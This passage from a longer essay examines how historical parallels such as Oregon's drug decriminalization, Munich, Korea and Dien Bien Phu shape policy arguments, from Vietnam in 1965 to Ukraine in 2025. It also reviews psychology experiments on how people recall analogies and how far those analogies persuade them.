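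Spencer suggests several ways Measure 110 could have increased deaths. With no threat of punishment, more people may use drugs, or use them more often. People who would get help only after an arrest may also lose that route to treatment. In Oregon almost nothing replaced that route, and fentanyl made every extra use more dangerous.

Oregon is a close parallel for another American state that proposes to replace arrest with a ticket and a hotline number, if that state also has fentanyl, long waiting lists for treatment and police with little interest in writing the tickets. The two cases would match on every point that matters, so legislators there should take Oregon's experience seriously as a warning, even though researchers still disagree about whether decriminalization increased overdose deaths. A smaller population or different voting patterns would not weaken the parallel much.

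The warning is much weaker for a European country that has little fentanyl and plans to set up commissions and pay for treatment first. Portugal is the closer parallel for such a country, and its drug deaths reportedly fell. British Columbia is also evidence against the general claim, since it did no worse than Ontario and Alberta on death rates. Humphreys notes that the effects were difficult to detect when California and Utah reduced possession of hard drugs from a felony to a lesser crime about a decade earlier.

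City Journal also treats Oregon as a test of whether prohibition causes the drug crisis. But selling drugs was still a crime in Oregon, so users kept buying from dealers without knowing how strong the drugs were. Some critics of prohibition say that legal, labelled drugs would be safer. They may be wrong, since legal opioids have caused widespread addiction, but Measure 110 didn't test their claim.

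The hardest case is an American state that has fentanyl and wants to adopt the whole Portuguese system, including its commissions. Oregon has a similar drug supply and Portugal has the same policy, but neither matches the state on both. The state's legislators would learn more by finding out whether the threat of a fine or a lost licence gets people who use fentanyl into treatment, and whether they stay.

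## Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu in decisions about war

Governments deciding whether to go to war have less time and fewer past cases to go on than legislators considering whether to copy Oregon, who can look at death rates. Since 1945, American and European leaders have kept returning to the same few cases: the Munich agreement of 1938, the Korean War, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu and, later, America's own war in Vietnam.

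### The lesson of Munich

In September 1938 Adolf Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where most people were German. The British and French prime ministers, Neville Chamberlain and Édouard Daladier, met him in Munich and agreed to let him have it. The Czechs had to wait in their hotel rooms while the others decided (Record, 1998, *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*). Hitler said that this was his last territorial demand in Europe, but his army was in Prague by March 1939 and he invaded Poland that September.

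The lesson most people drew from Munich is that concessions to an aggressor only invite more aggression, so democracies should stand firm early and fight if they have to. This lesson includes a counterfactual causal claim that if Britain and France had refused Hitler's demands in 1938, either he would have backed down or they would have beaten him with far less loss than the Allies eventually suffered.

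There is better evidence that a war in 1938 would have been less destructive than that Hitler would have backed down. Record points out that the Czechs had a formidable army and that their fortifications were in the Sudetenland. German generals, including the chief of the general staff, Franz Halder, opposed a war and were considering removing Hitler if the democracies stood up to him. Two years later Germany had defeated France. Chamberlain's defenders reply that Britain used the extra year to build the fighters and radar stations that saved it in 1940. But Germany was rearming too, and it acquired Czech tanks and arms factories.

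It is much less clear whether firmness would have *deterred* Hitler. He seems to have wanted a war in 1938, and he complained afterwards that Chamberlain had cheated him of it. A threat may therefore not have stopped him, although it might have prompted his generals to act against him.

Anyone who calls a new crisis "another Munich" needs to show that the aggressor, like Hitler, wants much more than he is asking for, and that resisting him now would do less harm than resisting him later. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, made the first claim about Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, when Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. In a letter to President Eisenhower, which Mumford (2015) quotes in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, Eden called the seizure "the opening gambit in a planned campaign" to expel Western influence from the Arab countries. He reminded Eisenhower that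 people had also wanted to wait for proof of Hitler's intentions in 1936.

Eisenhower was unconvinced. Britain attacked anyway, alongside France and Israel, but American financial pressure soon forced Britain to stop. Nasser kept the canal. Whatever his ambitions, Egypt had no army comparable to Germany's, and Europe did not suffer after Suez as it had after Munich.

### What an analogy does for a decision-maker

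Khong's *Analogies at War* sets out six things that a historical analogy helps leaders do: define the situation, assess the stakes, find a possible response, estimate its chances of success, judge whether it is morally right, and anticipate what could go wrong. His main case is the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965.

By July 1965, South Vietnam, an anti-communist state that the United States supported, was losing to the Viet Cong, communist-led insurgents backed by North Vietnam. Nearly 70,000 American troops were already there. That month the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed raising the number to about 175,000 and calling up 235,000 reservists.

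Besides Munich, officials had two later wars in mind. In June 1950 communist North Korea invaded the South. American-led forces under the United Nations flag drove the invaders out and pressed on into the North, until China entered the war and pushed them back. The 1953 armistice left Korea divided roughly where it had been before the war. In May 1954 the Viet Minh, Vietnam's communist-led independence movement, captured a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, a valley in the north of the country, and France gave up the war soon afterwards.

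The table gives the answers that someone reasoning from each case would be likely to reach in 1965.

| | Munich, 1938 | Korea, 1950–53 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the situation? | One step in a plan of conquest | One state attacking another, with larger communist powers behind it | A nationalist revolt against foreigners and the government they prop up |
| What is at stake? | A world war later on | The rest of the region, and trust in American promises | Much more for the Vietnamese than for the foreigners |
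| What should be done? | Refuse and, if necessary, fight | Send troops, but limit the war in the North | Negotiate and leave |
| Will it work? | Yes, if done early | Yes, at a price | Fighting on will not |
| Is it right? | Abandoning a small country is shameful | Defending a victim of aggression is right | Fighting on looks like colonial rule |
| What could go wrong? | Delay makes the war worse | China joins in | The public tires of a long war |

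The Munich and Korea analogies both supported fighting, but only Korea gave a reason to fight with restraint. Khong thinks this explains why President Lyndon Johnson bombed North Vietnam gradually and sent an army to the South, but rejected the much heavier attack on the North that some of his commanders wanted. Munich alone would have given Johnson little reason to hold back, while the Dien Bien Phu analogy would have led him to look for a way out.

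### The argument in July 1965

Johnson's advisers discussed McNamara's plan on 21 July. According to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, said that staying out would carry a greater risk of a third world war, and compared staying out to "our indolence at Munich". A few hours earlier, he had told the same people that South Vietnam had no tradition of national government and that they shouldn't take the present one seriously. This is a critical difference from Czechoslovakia, because the case for fighting in 1938 depends heavily on the Czechs having a working state and an army that could have done much of the fighting.

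George Ball, the under secretary of state and the main dissenter, asked whether the Viet Cong would avoid large battles with the Americans, as they had with the French. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that if the Americans kept harassing them, "they will have to fight somewhere". McNamara admitted that nobody knew what tactics the Viet Cong would adopt against 175,000 Americans. In Hesse's terms, whether they would avoid large battles was still an important part of the neutral analogy.

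After lunch Ball argued at length that the Americans faced a long war with a messy end at best. He said the enemy was "indigenous to the country" and the Americans couldn't see him. Three weeks earlier, Ball (1965) had written in *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam* that nobody could promise victory "no matter how many hundred thousand white, foreign troops we deploy". He now suggested making demands that Saigon was bound to refuse, so that it would ask the Americans to go. He expected Hanoi to take over the South as a result. He also said that his doubts had nothing to do with the morality of the war, so he was using the French parallel only as a forecast.

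Ball also drew on Korea, but for a different lesson. He showed Johnson a chart plotting American casualties in that war against public support, which had settled at about 50 per cent. He predicted that as casualties rose in Vietnam, Johnson would face growing pressure to strike harder at the North.

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had already replied to the French comparison on 30 June in *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, which listed several differences. France had been trying to restore colonial rule, he argued, while the Americans had come at Saigon's request. The French public disliked the war and French governments kept falling, while a Harris poll had just found that 62 per cent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis. And the French had already been fighting for seven years, the last four against far larger attacks than the Americans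 had yet faced.

Bundy's facts were mostly right, but he was comparing the end of one war with the beginning of another. The French had not been so weary at the start either. The question was how Americans would feel after several years of casualties, and Ball's chart was better evidence of that than a June 1965 poll. By August 1968, a majority of Americans were telling Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake.

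Bundy's own figures also make the military difference look modest. The French side had about 470,000 men against 350,000, or 1.3 to one. The Americans and South Vietnamese had about 320,000 against as many as 194,000, or 1.6 to one. The second figure excludes the North Vietnamese army of more than 300,000, which had so far mostly stayed at home. Officials in Washington saw a real difference between the American role and French colonial rule, but it would help in the war only if Vietnamese villagers also saw it, and the memo gives no evidence that they did.

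Still, Bundy was right that the Americans had far more firepower than the French. No American garrison fell as Dien Bien Phu had, even at Khe Sanh in 1968, where many expected it. The French parallel failed as a forecast of a lost battle, but it held in that the Americans also tired of the war and left while the enemy was still fighting.

### Testing the Korean parallel

Intervention saved South Korea partly because the North had sent an army across a border. That army had to hold ground, so the Americans could find it and push it back. Korea is also a narrow peninsula, so once the front had settled, the defenders could hold a line from sea to sea. A South Korean government could run the country and raise troops behind that line.

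Most of the Viet Cong lived in South Vietnam, so there was no army to push back across a line, and no front line could have shut out fighters who were already in the villages. Bundy's memo puts their strength at 64,600 regulars, up to 100,000 guerrillas and militia, and 30,000 political staff, and says they probably controlled more than three million people. Men and supplies also arrived from the North through the country's long jungle frontier with Laos and Cambodia.

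Ball had already argued much of this in October 1964, in a secret memo with a section on why South Vietnam was not Korea. He noted that the UN had backed the Korean War and other countries had sent troops. South Korea also had a stable government, its people were fresh while the Vietnamese had been at war for almost twenty years, and the Korean War had begun with a classic invasion by 100,000 men. UN backing and allied troops mattered more to the cost and legitimacy of the war than to whether it could succeed. The other three conditions helped intervention succeed in Korea, and none of them was present in South Vietnam.

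Defenders of the parallel with Korea could say that the insurgency was a disguised invasion. In April 1965 President Johnson declared that North Vietnam "has attacked the independent nation of South Viet-Nam". In the extract that the historian KC Johnson reproduces, the president concedes that some southerners were taking part, but says that trained men, orders and arms flowed constantly from the North. Much of this was true. Hanoi had approved armed struggle in the South in 1959, and the war ended in 1975 with North Vietnamese tanks in Saigon. By then the war looked much more like Korea, but the American troops had gone. In 1965 it was both an outside attack and an internal revolt, and the Korean precedent was useful only for dealing with the attack.

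The Korean analogy was more useful as a warning about China. Gurtov, in *From Korea to Vietnam*, calls the two wars "of a piece", connected by American global strategy and by China's worries about its own security. China let Washington know that it would fight if the Americans invaded North Vietnam, and over several years it sent some 320,000 support troops there. Johnson never invaded, and China stayed out of the ground war. Nobody can prove that an invasion would have brought China in, but it would have recreated the conditions that did so in Korea, with a hostile army advancing on China's border through a communist neighbour. Johnson could have taken this warning seriously without believing that intervention would work as it had in Korea.

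### Whether analogies cause decisions or excuse them

Historical analogies may have had little to do with why Johnson went to war. Sceptics think that leaders choose a policy for other reasons and then look for a precedent to justify it. Record, who believes that Munich mattered a great deal, says that Johnson was driven at least as much by fear of a domestic backlash if he seemed soft on communism. According to Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, John McNaughton, one of McNamara's senior officials, weighted America's aims in Vietnam and gave 70 per cent to avoiding a humiliating defeat, which an official can want without knowing any history. He gave 20 per cent to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands and 10 per cent to a better life for the South Vietnamese.

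Khong answers that officials also used these analogies in private. If Korea and Munich had been only for show, they should have appeared in speeches but not in the secret memos and closed meetings where they were common. Many of the officials he interviewed said that the analogies had mattered to them. He also points out that the Korean analogy fits the limited war that Johnson chose.

This rules out the crudest version of the sceptics' case, that analogies are only for the public. But officials also have people to persuade in private. Lodge brought up Munich in front of a president who had not yet decided, and Eden's private letter was also an attempt to win over Eisenhower. Officials interviewed years later may prefer to remember an honest misreading of history rather than a calculation about votes. The fit with Korea is suggestive, but a president who wanted neither to lose South Vietnam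 nor to put his domestic programme at risk might have chosen a limited war anyway.

Diaries and family letters are better evidence, since their writers have hardly anyone to persuade. Inboden (2013), in *Statecraft, Decision-Making, and the Varieties of Historical Experience*, quotes a letter that President George H. W. Bush wrote to his children on 31 December 1990, two weeks before the war to expel Iraq from Kuwait. Bush wondered how many people would have survived the Second World War "if appeasement had given way to force" sooner. In his diary the following February, he wrote that he didn't want "another draw, another Vietnam". He clearly believed in these parallels. But he had ordered more troops to the Gulf before he wrote the letter, so he may have been reassuring himself about a choice he had largely made. Inboden leaves open whether the Munich analogy led Bush to fight, shaped how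 he built his coalition, or only served as rhetoric.

The most telling cases are those in which an analogy seems to have changed somebody's mind. The historian Ernest May found one in Korea. In 1947 the American military chiefs had advised that the country was of little strategic interest, and by mid-1949 nearly all the American troops had left. When the North invaded a year later, President Harry Truman flew back to Washington thinking, by his own account, of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where the democracies had let aggressors have their way in the 1930s. Within a week he had committed ground troops. The invasion was also new information about what the communist powers would dare to do, but Truman used the 1930s to interpret it. He saw it as the kind of test that Hitler's opponents had failed, rather than as a civil war between two Korean governments.

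The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests. McNaughton's fear for America's "reputation as a guarantor" depended on the belief that a defeat in Saigon would damage that reputation in places like Berlin. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the July meeting that if communists saw America abandon a commitment, he didn't know "where they will stay their hand". This is the lesson of Munich, though Rusk didn't name it there. Analogies probably seldom send a country to war by themselves, but they can make a defeat look more dangerous than it is and some options seem hardly worth discussing.

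### How leaders pick their lessons

In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), May concluded that policymakers are often influenced by what they think history teaches, and that they ordinarily use it badly. They seize on the first parallel that comes to mind and seldom look for another or ask whether it fits. (He later worked out remedies with the political scientist Richard Neustadt.)

In a 1976 book that Mumford summarises, the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that people favour parallels with events they lived through, events that marked their generation when it was young, and the last war. Eden had resigned as Chamberlain's foreign secretary in 1938 over policy towards the dictators. Rusk had run Far Eastern affairs at the State Department during the Korean War. Ball had been a lawyer for the French government while it was losing in Indochina. He drew his parallel from experience, much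 as the people he was arguing with did, but his was better because of the reasons he gave for it.

Jervis also argued that people pay more attention to what happened than to why it happened. They remember that appeasement came before a world war, so they avoid appeasement. This leaves out the prior association, the link between the two events that must also hold in the new case. As a result, he wrote in a line Inboden quotes, "those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes".

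Officials determined not to repeat Munich had taken the United States into Vietnam, and after 1975 their successors were determined not to repeat Vietnam. In 1984 Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, set six tests for using force, including a vital interest, clear objectives, public support and the failure of every alternative. Jeffrey Record notes that the Second World War is the only American war that has met all six. Critics complained that a government that uses force only as a last resort may act too late, as Chamberlain did.

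People disagree about what Vietnam teaches. *History and Foreign Policy*, from the American think tank FPRI, observes that some take it as a warning about the limits of American power, while others point to the atrocities that followed in Cambodia and Laos and conclude that America should have used its power more assertively. According to Mumford, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 President George W. Bush worried about losing the public's trust as Johnson had, Colin Powell worried about fighting without a strategy, and Donald Rumsfeld concluded from Vietnam that one shouldn't pause the bombing.

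### Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In November 2025 Donald Trump's administration proposed a 28-point peace plan that required Ukraine to give up land, including part of the Donetsk region its army still held. The debate that followed, which continued into 2026, was partly about whether Munich or Vietnam was the better parallel. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told his European counterparts that no plan could work if it was "based on appeasement of the aggressor", as ECFR's *A tale of two buildings* (2025) reports.

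The comparison with Munich is closer than most, even without calling Vladimir Putin another Hitler. The unoccupied part of Donetsk contains some of Ukraine's strongest fortifications, as the Sudetenland did Czechoslovakia's, so giving it up would make a later attack easier. Russia also agreed to ceasefires in 2014 and 2015, then invaded on a much larger scale. If it wants to control all of Ukraine, a promise to stop at Donetsk is about as unreliable as Hitler's promise to stop at the Sudetenland.

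The parallel with Munich depends on whether Russia wants more than one region of Ukraine. Putin has written that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, which suggests that his aims go well beyond one region. But a government can want a whole country and still settle for less once it has learned how hard conquest is. By late 2025 Russia had been fighting for almost four years and had not yet taken all of Donetsk, whereas Hitler got everything he asked for at Munich without a battle.

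The timing is different too, because the lesson of Munich is to stop an aggressor early, when it is easier, and that chance had gone by 2025. The argument would have been stronger in 2014. It still supports a claim about deterrence, that Russia would attack again after a settlement that rewarded it, but would not if Ukraine stayed well armed and had reliable allies. People can accept this claim and still support a ceasefire that leaves Ukraine able to defend itself.

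Russia has nuclear weapons, which Hitler did not have. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) argues that anyone who draws the parallel is committed to treating such differences as unimportant, a view it considers defensible but much harder to defend than the bare statement that this is another Munich. Russia's weapons make firmness riskier, because a government facing defeat might use them. But NATO also has nuclear weapons, which makes a Russian march on Warsaw less likely than Hitler's was. A supporter of firmness could add that if nuclear threats win territory once, other governments will try them.

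Jeremy Shapiro, who wrote the ECFR article, sees some truth in both parallels but thinks Europeans have relied too much on Munich. He reads Vietnam as a warning against open-ended wars in which the public loses patience and a country that set out to prove its credibility ends up with less of it. Because the West is richer and stronger than Russia, he thinks it can risk trying a peace that might fail. He wants Europeans to improve Trump's plan instead of undermining it. He suggests that Munich dominates in Europe because Europeans "managed to avoid Vietnam", although France fought its own war there from 1946 to 1954.

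This argument is strongest on the question of what more fighting would achieve. If neither side can win without unacceptable losses, another two years of war may end in much the same settlement with many more dead. So the Vietnam parallel depends on a forecast of whether continued Western support would improve the terms Ukraine could get, or only postpone them while the risk of a wider war remained.

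In other respects the parallel is poor. Ball told Johnson that it would be "a vastly different story" if America were helping a country with a stable, viable government. Ukraine has an elected government and an army that has fought hard for years, and Western countries have sent it weapons and money but no armies, so most of Ball's objections to the war in Vietnam would not apply. In discussing what the West can risk, Shapiro also overlooks the Ukrainians, who would bear most of the risk because Russia would be attacking them again if the peace failed. The Czechs in their hotel rooms at Munich might have raised the same objection.

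Of the wars in this section, Korea may be the closest match to the war in Ukraine. Both began with a conventional invasion across a border and became long stalemates, with talks held while the fighting went on. The 1953 armistice has lasted for more than seventy years without a peace treaty, which makes it an attractive precedent for a ceasefire in Ukraine. But the United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea and has kept troops there ever since. If that is why the armistice held, Korea gives little support to a ceasefire that leaves Ukraine without a comparable guarantee. An ally that gave one would also have to be willing to fight Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads, whereas North Korea had none of its own in 1953.

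## How people choose parallels and how far parallels persuade them

Eden, Rusk and Ball each argued from a case they had lived through. We can't tell from the record of a single decision whether the person would have thought of a different case if the crisis had looked slightly different. Psychologists can test this by giving people a source case, then a new problem, and seeing whether they connect the two.

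### Which cases come to mind

The best-known experiments use a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only there. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads to it. He splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time.

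In one experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of recall, and then tried the puzzle. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, only three solved it, and two of those three said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, so most of those without a hint failed because they didn't think of using it.

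Reading the story while stuck on the puzzle didn't help much more. In another experiment, 20 students worked on the puzzle for ten minutes, read and recalled the story, and then went back to the puzzle. Of the 18 who hadn't already solved it, seven did so before getting a hint. These groups were small, but Pedone (2001) reports a similar pattern in Gick and Holyoak's experiments of 1980 and 1983. About 10 per cent of people solved the puzzle with no story, about 30 per cent after reading one, and roughly another 50 per cent after a hint to use it.

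Using a parallel can make people think of fewer other solutions. Students who had read the fortress story and knew it might help offered an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 among students who had read no story. Of the students without a story, 28 per cent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or changing its sensitivity to the rays, but only 2 per cent of those with the story did. The narrower range of ideas did little harm in this case because the story pointed to a good answer.

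A parallel can also lead to a bad answer. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to make up their own plans for the general before they saw the tumour puzzle. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups down the same road one after another, and ten of these later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading the rays out would fail under the rules of the puzzle, because they would still damage the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The students had instructions to write down every idea, so some may not have believed this one would work.

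The fortress story may be hard to recall because armies and tumours look so different. Another psychologist, Keane, first gave people a story about a surgeon instead. They thought of it much more often than the military one, although they could apply either equally well once they had it in mind.

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, had people read a set of stories, then later read new ones and write down any of the originals that came to mind. Some of the new stories had similar characters and events to an original but a different plot, while others had different characters but the same chain of causes. People were reminded mainly by the characters and other surface details. But when they rated how well conclusions from one story would apply to the other, their ratings depended on whether the two stories shared the same chain of causes.

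People can often recognise a good match when they have both cases in front of them, but on their own they are more likely to think of a case that only looks similar. In a further experiment, Gentner and colleagues found that people who had to choose between possible matches could tell them apart by their causal structure, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. Expertise helps, but in a study of mathematicians that Gentner's team cites, both experts and novices often began by recalling a misleading problem that looked similar. The experts rejected it more quickly.

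May found that policymakers tend to seize on the first parallel that comes to mind. This is worrying because irrelevant details can influence which policy people favour. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis. He added details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam but had no bearing on what should be done. For example, refugees fled in railway boxcars in one version and in small boats in the other. Students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention than those who read the Vietnam version.

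The way refugees travel doesn't indicate whether intervention will succeed. A real government has far more information than these students had, and advisers who can object to a bad comparison. But the effect doesn't seem limited to foreign policy. In another of Gilovich's studies, people rated football players higher when the players' descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

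### If Saddam Hussein is Hitler

In a public debate the speaker usually supplies the source case, but listeners still have to work out who corresponds to whom. Before the Gulf War of 1991, supporters of military action often likened Saddam Hussein to Hitler. In the first two days after the war began, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 students in Los Angeles to assume that this comparison was right and to find matches from the Second World War for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush (*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, 1992).

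Students could reasonably match Bush with either Franklin Roosevelt or Winston Churchill. He was the American president, as Roosevelt had been, but he also led the early opposition to an aggressor, as Churchill had done, whereas the United States stayed out of World War II until Japan attacked it. Many students didn't know enough to choose. Forty-one gave no match for Bush, the United States or both, and only 42 of the 122 answered fully enough to be included in the main analysis.

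In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War. All four were accurate, but they emphasised different people and countries. The table shows the answers of the students who gave one clear match each for Bush and the United States.

| Who Bush is | What the United States of 1991 is | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt | The wartime United States | 21 | 20 |
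| Churchill | Britain | 13 | 24 |
| Roosevelt | Britain | 2 | 5 |
| Churchill | The wartime United States | 6 | 1 |

In both experiments, more than four-fifths of these students matched the leader and his country with another leader and that leader's own country. Two of the histories were written to separate leader from country, for instance by stressing Roosevelt's personal role and playing down what his country did, but 86 per cent of the students who read them still gave a consistent pair. The choice also affected the other matches. In the first experiment, among students who found a match for Saudi Arabia, half of those who had matched the United States with itself chose Britain, while none of those who had matched the United States with Britain did.

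As structure-mapping theory would predict, people try to make the parts of a parallel fit together, which makes the parallel coherent but not necessarily true. Participants who read histories emphasising Churchill and Britain mostly gave the opposite answers from those who read histories emphasising Roosevelt and America, although the facts about the Gulf were the same. A speaker can therefore influence how an audience completes a parallel by telling an accurate but selective story about the source case.

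The country people match to Kuwait can affect the policy they favor. Most students who gave Kuwait more than one match chose Poland and Austria. Hitler took Austria without a fight in 1938, while Britain and France went to war over Poland. Someone who thinks of Kuwait as Austria may conclude that there is still time to stop the aggressor before a wider war, while someone who thinks of it as Poland may conclude that the wider war has already begun.

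Spellman and Holyoak write that it would be no great exaggeration to say that the United States went to war over an analogy. Their experiments don't test that claim. The researchers told students to complete the comparison whether or not they thought it appropriate, so the answers show how students understood it, not whether it persuaded them.

### Births and divorces in Quebec

Blanchette and Dunbar (1997), in *Constraints Underlying Analogy use in a Real-World Context*, collected 434 articles about Quebec's 1995 referendum on leaving Canada, which appeared in three Montreal newspapers during one week of the campaign. They found 234 different analogies, and 179 of these (76.5 per cent) came from outside politics, most often from religion and magic, sport and family life. Independence was compared to the birth of a baby, or to a divorce. This is surprising if surface likeness largely determines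 what people recall, because campaigners should then mostly compare political events with other political events.

Newspaper evidence doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory results, because newspapers print only the parallels people have made, not the useful ones nobody thought of. Gick and Holyoak could count how often students missed a useful parallel because they knew which story each student had read.

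The tasks were also different. A student with the medical puzzle has to recall one particular story without knowing that it will help, while a campaigner already knows the conclusion and can search for anything that supports it. Someone who wants independence to sound painful can compare it to divorce, an obvious example of a painful separation, without remembering any particular divorce.

Gentner's *Analogy* reports that people produced many more analogies when they had to write a persuasive argument than when they had to recall a story. Critics replied that people might be inventing the analogies rather than remembering them. Trench and Minervino therefore used popular films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants read about a new situation with the same underlying pattern as a film and had to come up with a persuasive analogy. When the situation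 also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when it didn't.

Surface likeness affects what people remember when they are trying to persuade someone, but it doesn't prevent them from using distant parallels. It can also help them find good ones because, as Gentner points out, things that look alike in ordinary life often work alike. A health minister facing a new flu outbreak, for example, should probably think of earlier flu outbreaks before military campaigns.

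Blanchette and Dunbar suggest that Quebec's campaigners chose sources that were familiar to the audience, simplified a complicated question and carried a suitable emotion. Two coders judged whether each source was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral in itself. Of the sources they agreed on, only 15 per cent were neutral. The researchers' later article, *Analogy use in naturalistic settings* (2001), again examines the influence of the audience, emotion and the speaker's goals.

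The two sides drew their analogies from the same categories of source but never used the same source. If one side compared independence to a birth, the other could compare it to a divorce without disputing the first comparison. That may be effective campaigning, but it doesn't help voters understand what either comparison predicts. To learn something from the divorce comparison, they would have to ask what makes divorces costly, such as dividing the property and debts, and whether Quebec and Canada would face the same difficulty.

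### Presidents who cite history

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments with 4,444 Americans that tested whether historical parallels win support for a president's foreign policy. Participants read about an invented crisis set in 2030 and the president's response to it. Some also read a historical parallel that the president used to justify the response. In the first two experiments, the others read no justification.

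| Invented crisis | The president's decision | Parallel | Clear rise in support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | A strong military response | Munich | Yes |
| China builds a military base in Panama | A naval blockade | The Cuban missile crisis | Yes |
| Mass killing of the Rohingya in Myanmar | Military intervention | The Bosnian War | Yes |
| A nuclear crisis with Iran | A limited strike, but no attempt to change the regime | The Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War | No |

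The main question was whether the president had chosen the best strategy. On average, a parallel raised the share who agreed by 7.4 percentage points, or 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The effect was broadly similar among Democrats and Republicans, and among hawks and doves.

Vietnam and the Philippines, the two parallels used for Iran, had no clear effect. Blair and colleagues think this is because both were arguments against changing the regime and did little to show that a limited strike would work. If so, participants paid some attention to what each parallel supported. But it made no difference whether the president described Bosnia as a success that had saved lives or as a failure because America had acted too late.

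The parallels also improved people's views of the president and the policy. The share who credited the president with good qualities rose by 14.2 points, the share who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8, and the share who thought its benefits would outweigh its costs by 5.8. Blair and colleagues had predicted that citing history would make a leader seem competent, intelligent and well informed. A president can make that impression even with a badly chosen parallel if listeners don't know enough history to notice.

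The third experiment used the Taiwan crisis scenario again, with two other justifications. In one, the president relied on a gut feeling that China wanted to expand and that letting it take Taiwan would encourage further conquests. In the other, experts from the State and Defense Departments had reached the same conclusion. The Munich parallel persuaded people more than the gut feeling, but there was no detectable difference between the parallel and the experts' conclusion. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), the published version of the study, adds that appeals to experts work in much the same way as parallels, and calls analogies one of many potentially effective devices.

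This makes the figure of 7.4 points less impressive, because much of it may come from giving people a respectable reason, which the comparison group didn't have. The participants were also members of the public, not officials. Blair and colleagues expect officials to respond similarly, because experiments on the public have tended to give similar results with elites, but they haven't tested this.

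### Zelensky's speeches and the household budget

After Russia's invasion in February 2022, Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, drew parallels from each country's past when he spoke to foreign audiences. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) tested excerpts from these speeches in four countries. British participants read about the Second World War, Americans about Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Germans and Israelis about the Holocaust. The excerpts produced emotions that matched their content in all four countries, but they increased support for helping Ukraine only in Israel.

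Another familiar parallel compares the government's finances with a household budget. Politicians use it to argue that a country, like a family, must not keep spending more than it earns. Barnes and Hicks studied it in Britain in 2022 and found no sign that it made people more eager to reduce the deficit. People who already wanted spending cuts seemed to adopt the comparison to justify them. Blair and colleagues say that most of the evidence before their own, including this study, showed weak effects or none.

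A survey may find that people who accept the comparison between government and household budgets also favour spending cuts. The comparison may have convinced them, or they may have favoured cuts before they accepted it. Surveys alone could easily miss the second possibility. A similar question underlies the dispute over whether the parallels with Munich and Korea led Johnson's officials to fight in Vietnam or only helped them defend the decision.

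### Why the results differ

Some of the difference comes from what the researchers asked. Participants can agree that an imaginary president chose the best strategy without giving anything up. Supporting aid to Ukraine means giving up some of their own country's money or weapons, and supporting a smaller deficit may mean higher taxes or worse services. People can admire how a leader argues for a policy and still be unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires.

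People also knew much more about some of the speakers and events than others. Nobody had an opinion about a Panamanian crisis in 2030 before reading about it, so a sentence about Cuba could be much of the information they had. Zelensky was famous, the war in Ukraine was in the news, and British voters had been hearing about household budgets for years, so many people had presumably already made up their minds. Israel may have been different because people there thought their country was doing too little for Ukraine, which made an appeal more likely to work.

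A parallel may mostly persuade people already inclined to agree with it. In a Chilean study that Blair and colleagues cite, comparing police brutality with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already disposed towards it, such as those on the left. But in Blair and colleagues' own experiments, the effects were much the same across parties, perhaps because the crisis was hypothetical and the parties had no established position on it.

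A parallel could also be more persuasive when it directly supports the proposed policy. The president used Munich to argue for resisting China. Pearl Harbor and the Holocaust convey how terrible it is to be attacked, but someone can accept that and still doubt that more weapons will help. This would fit the weak results for Vietnam and the Philippines in the Iranian crisis, where the parallel didn't directly support the president's choice.

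Nobody can yet say how much each of these explanations contributes, because the studies differ in several ways at once. A better test would attribute the same parallel to a real speaker and an invented one, and ask the same participants whether the speaker was right and what they themselves were willing to give up.

### Persuasive parallels and sound ones

None of these experiments measured whether a parallel held. This was impossible for the Taiwan crisis because the war was imaginary and had no outcome, but the Munich parallel still increased confidence in the president. The Holocaust comparison increased support for Ukraine in Israel but not in Germany. Zelensky's words to the two countries differed, but the degree to which the invasion of Ukraine resembles the Holocaust is the same for both audiences.

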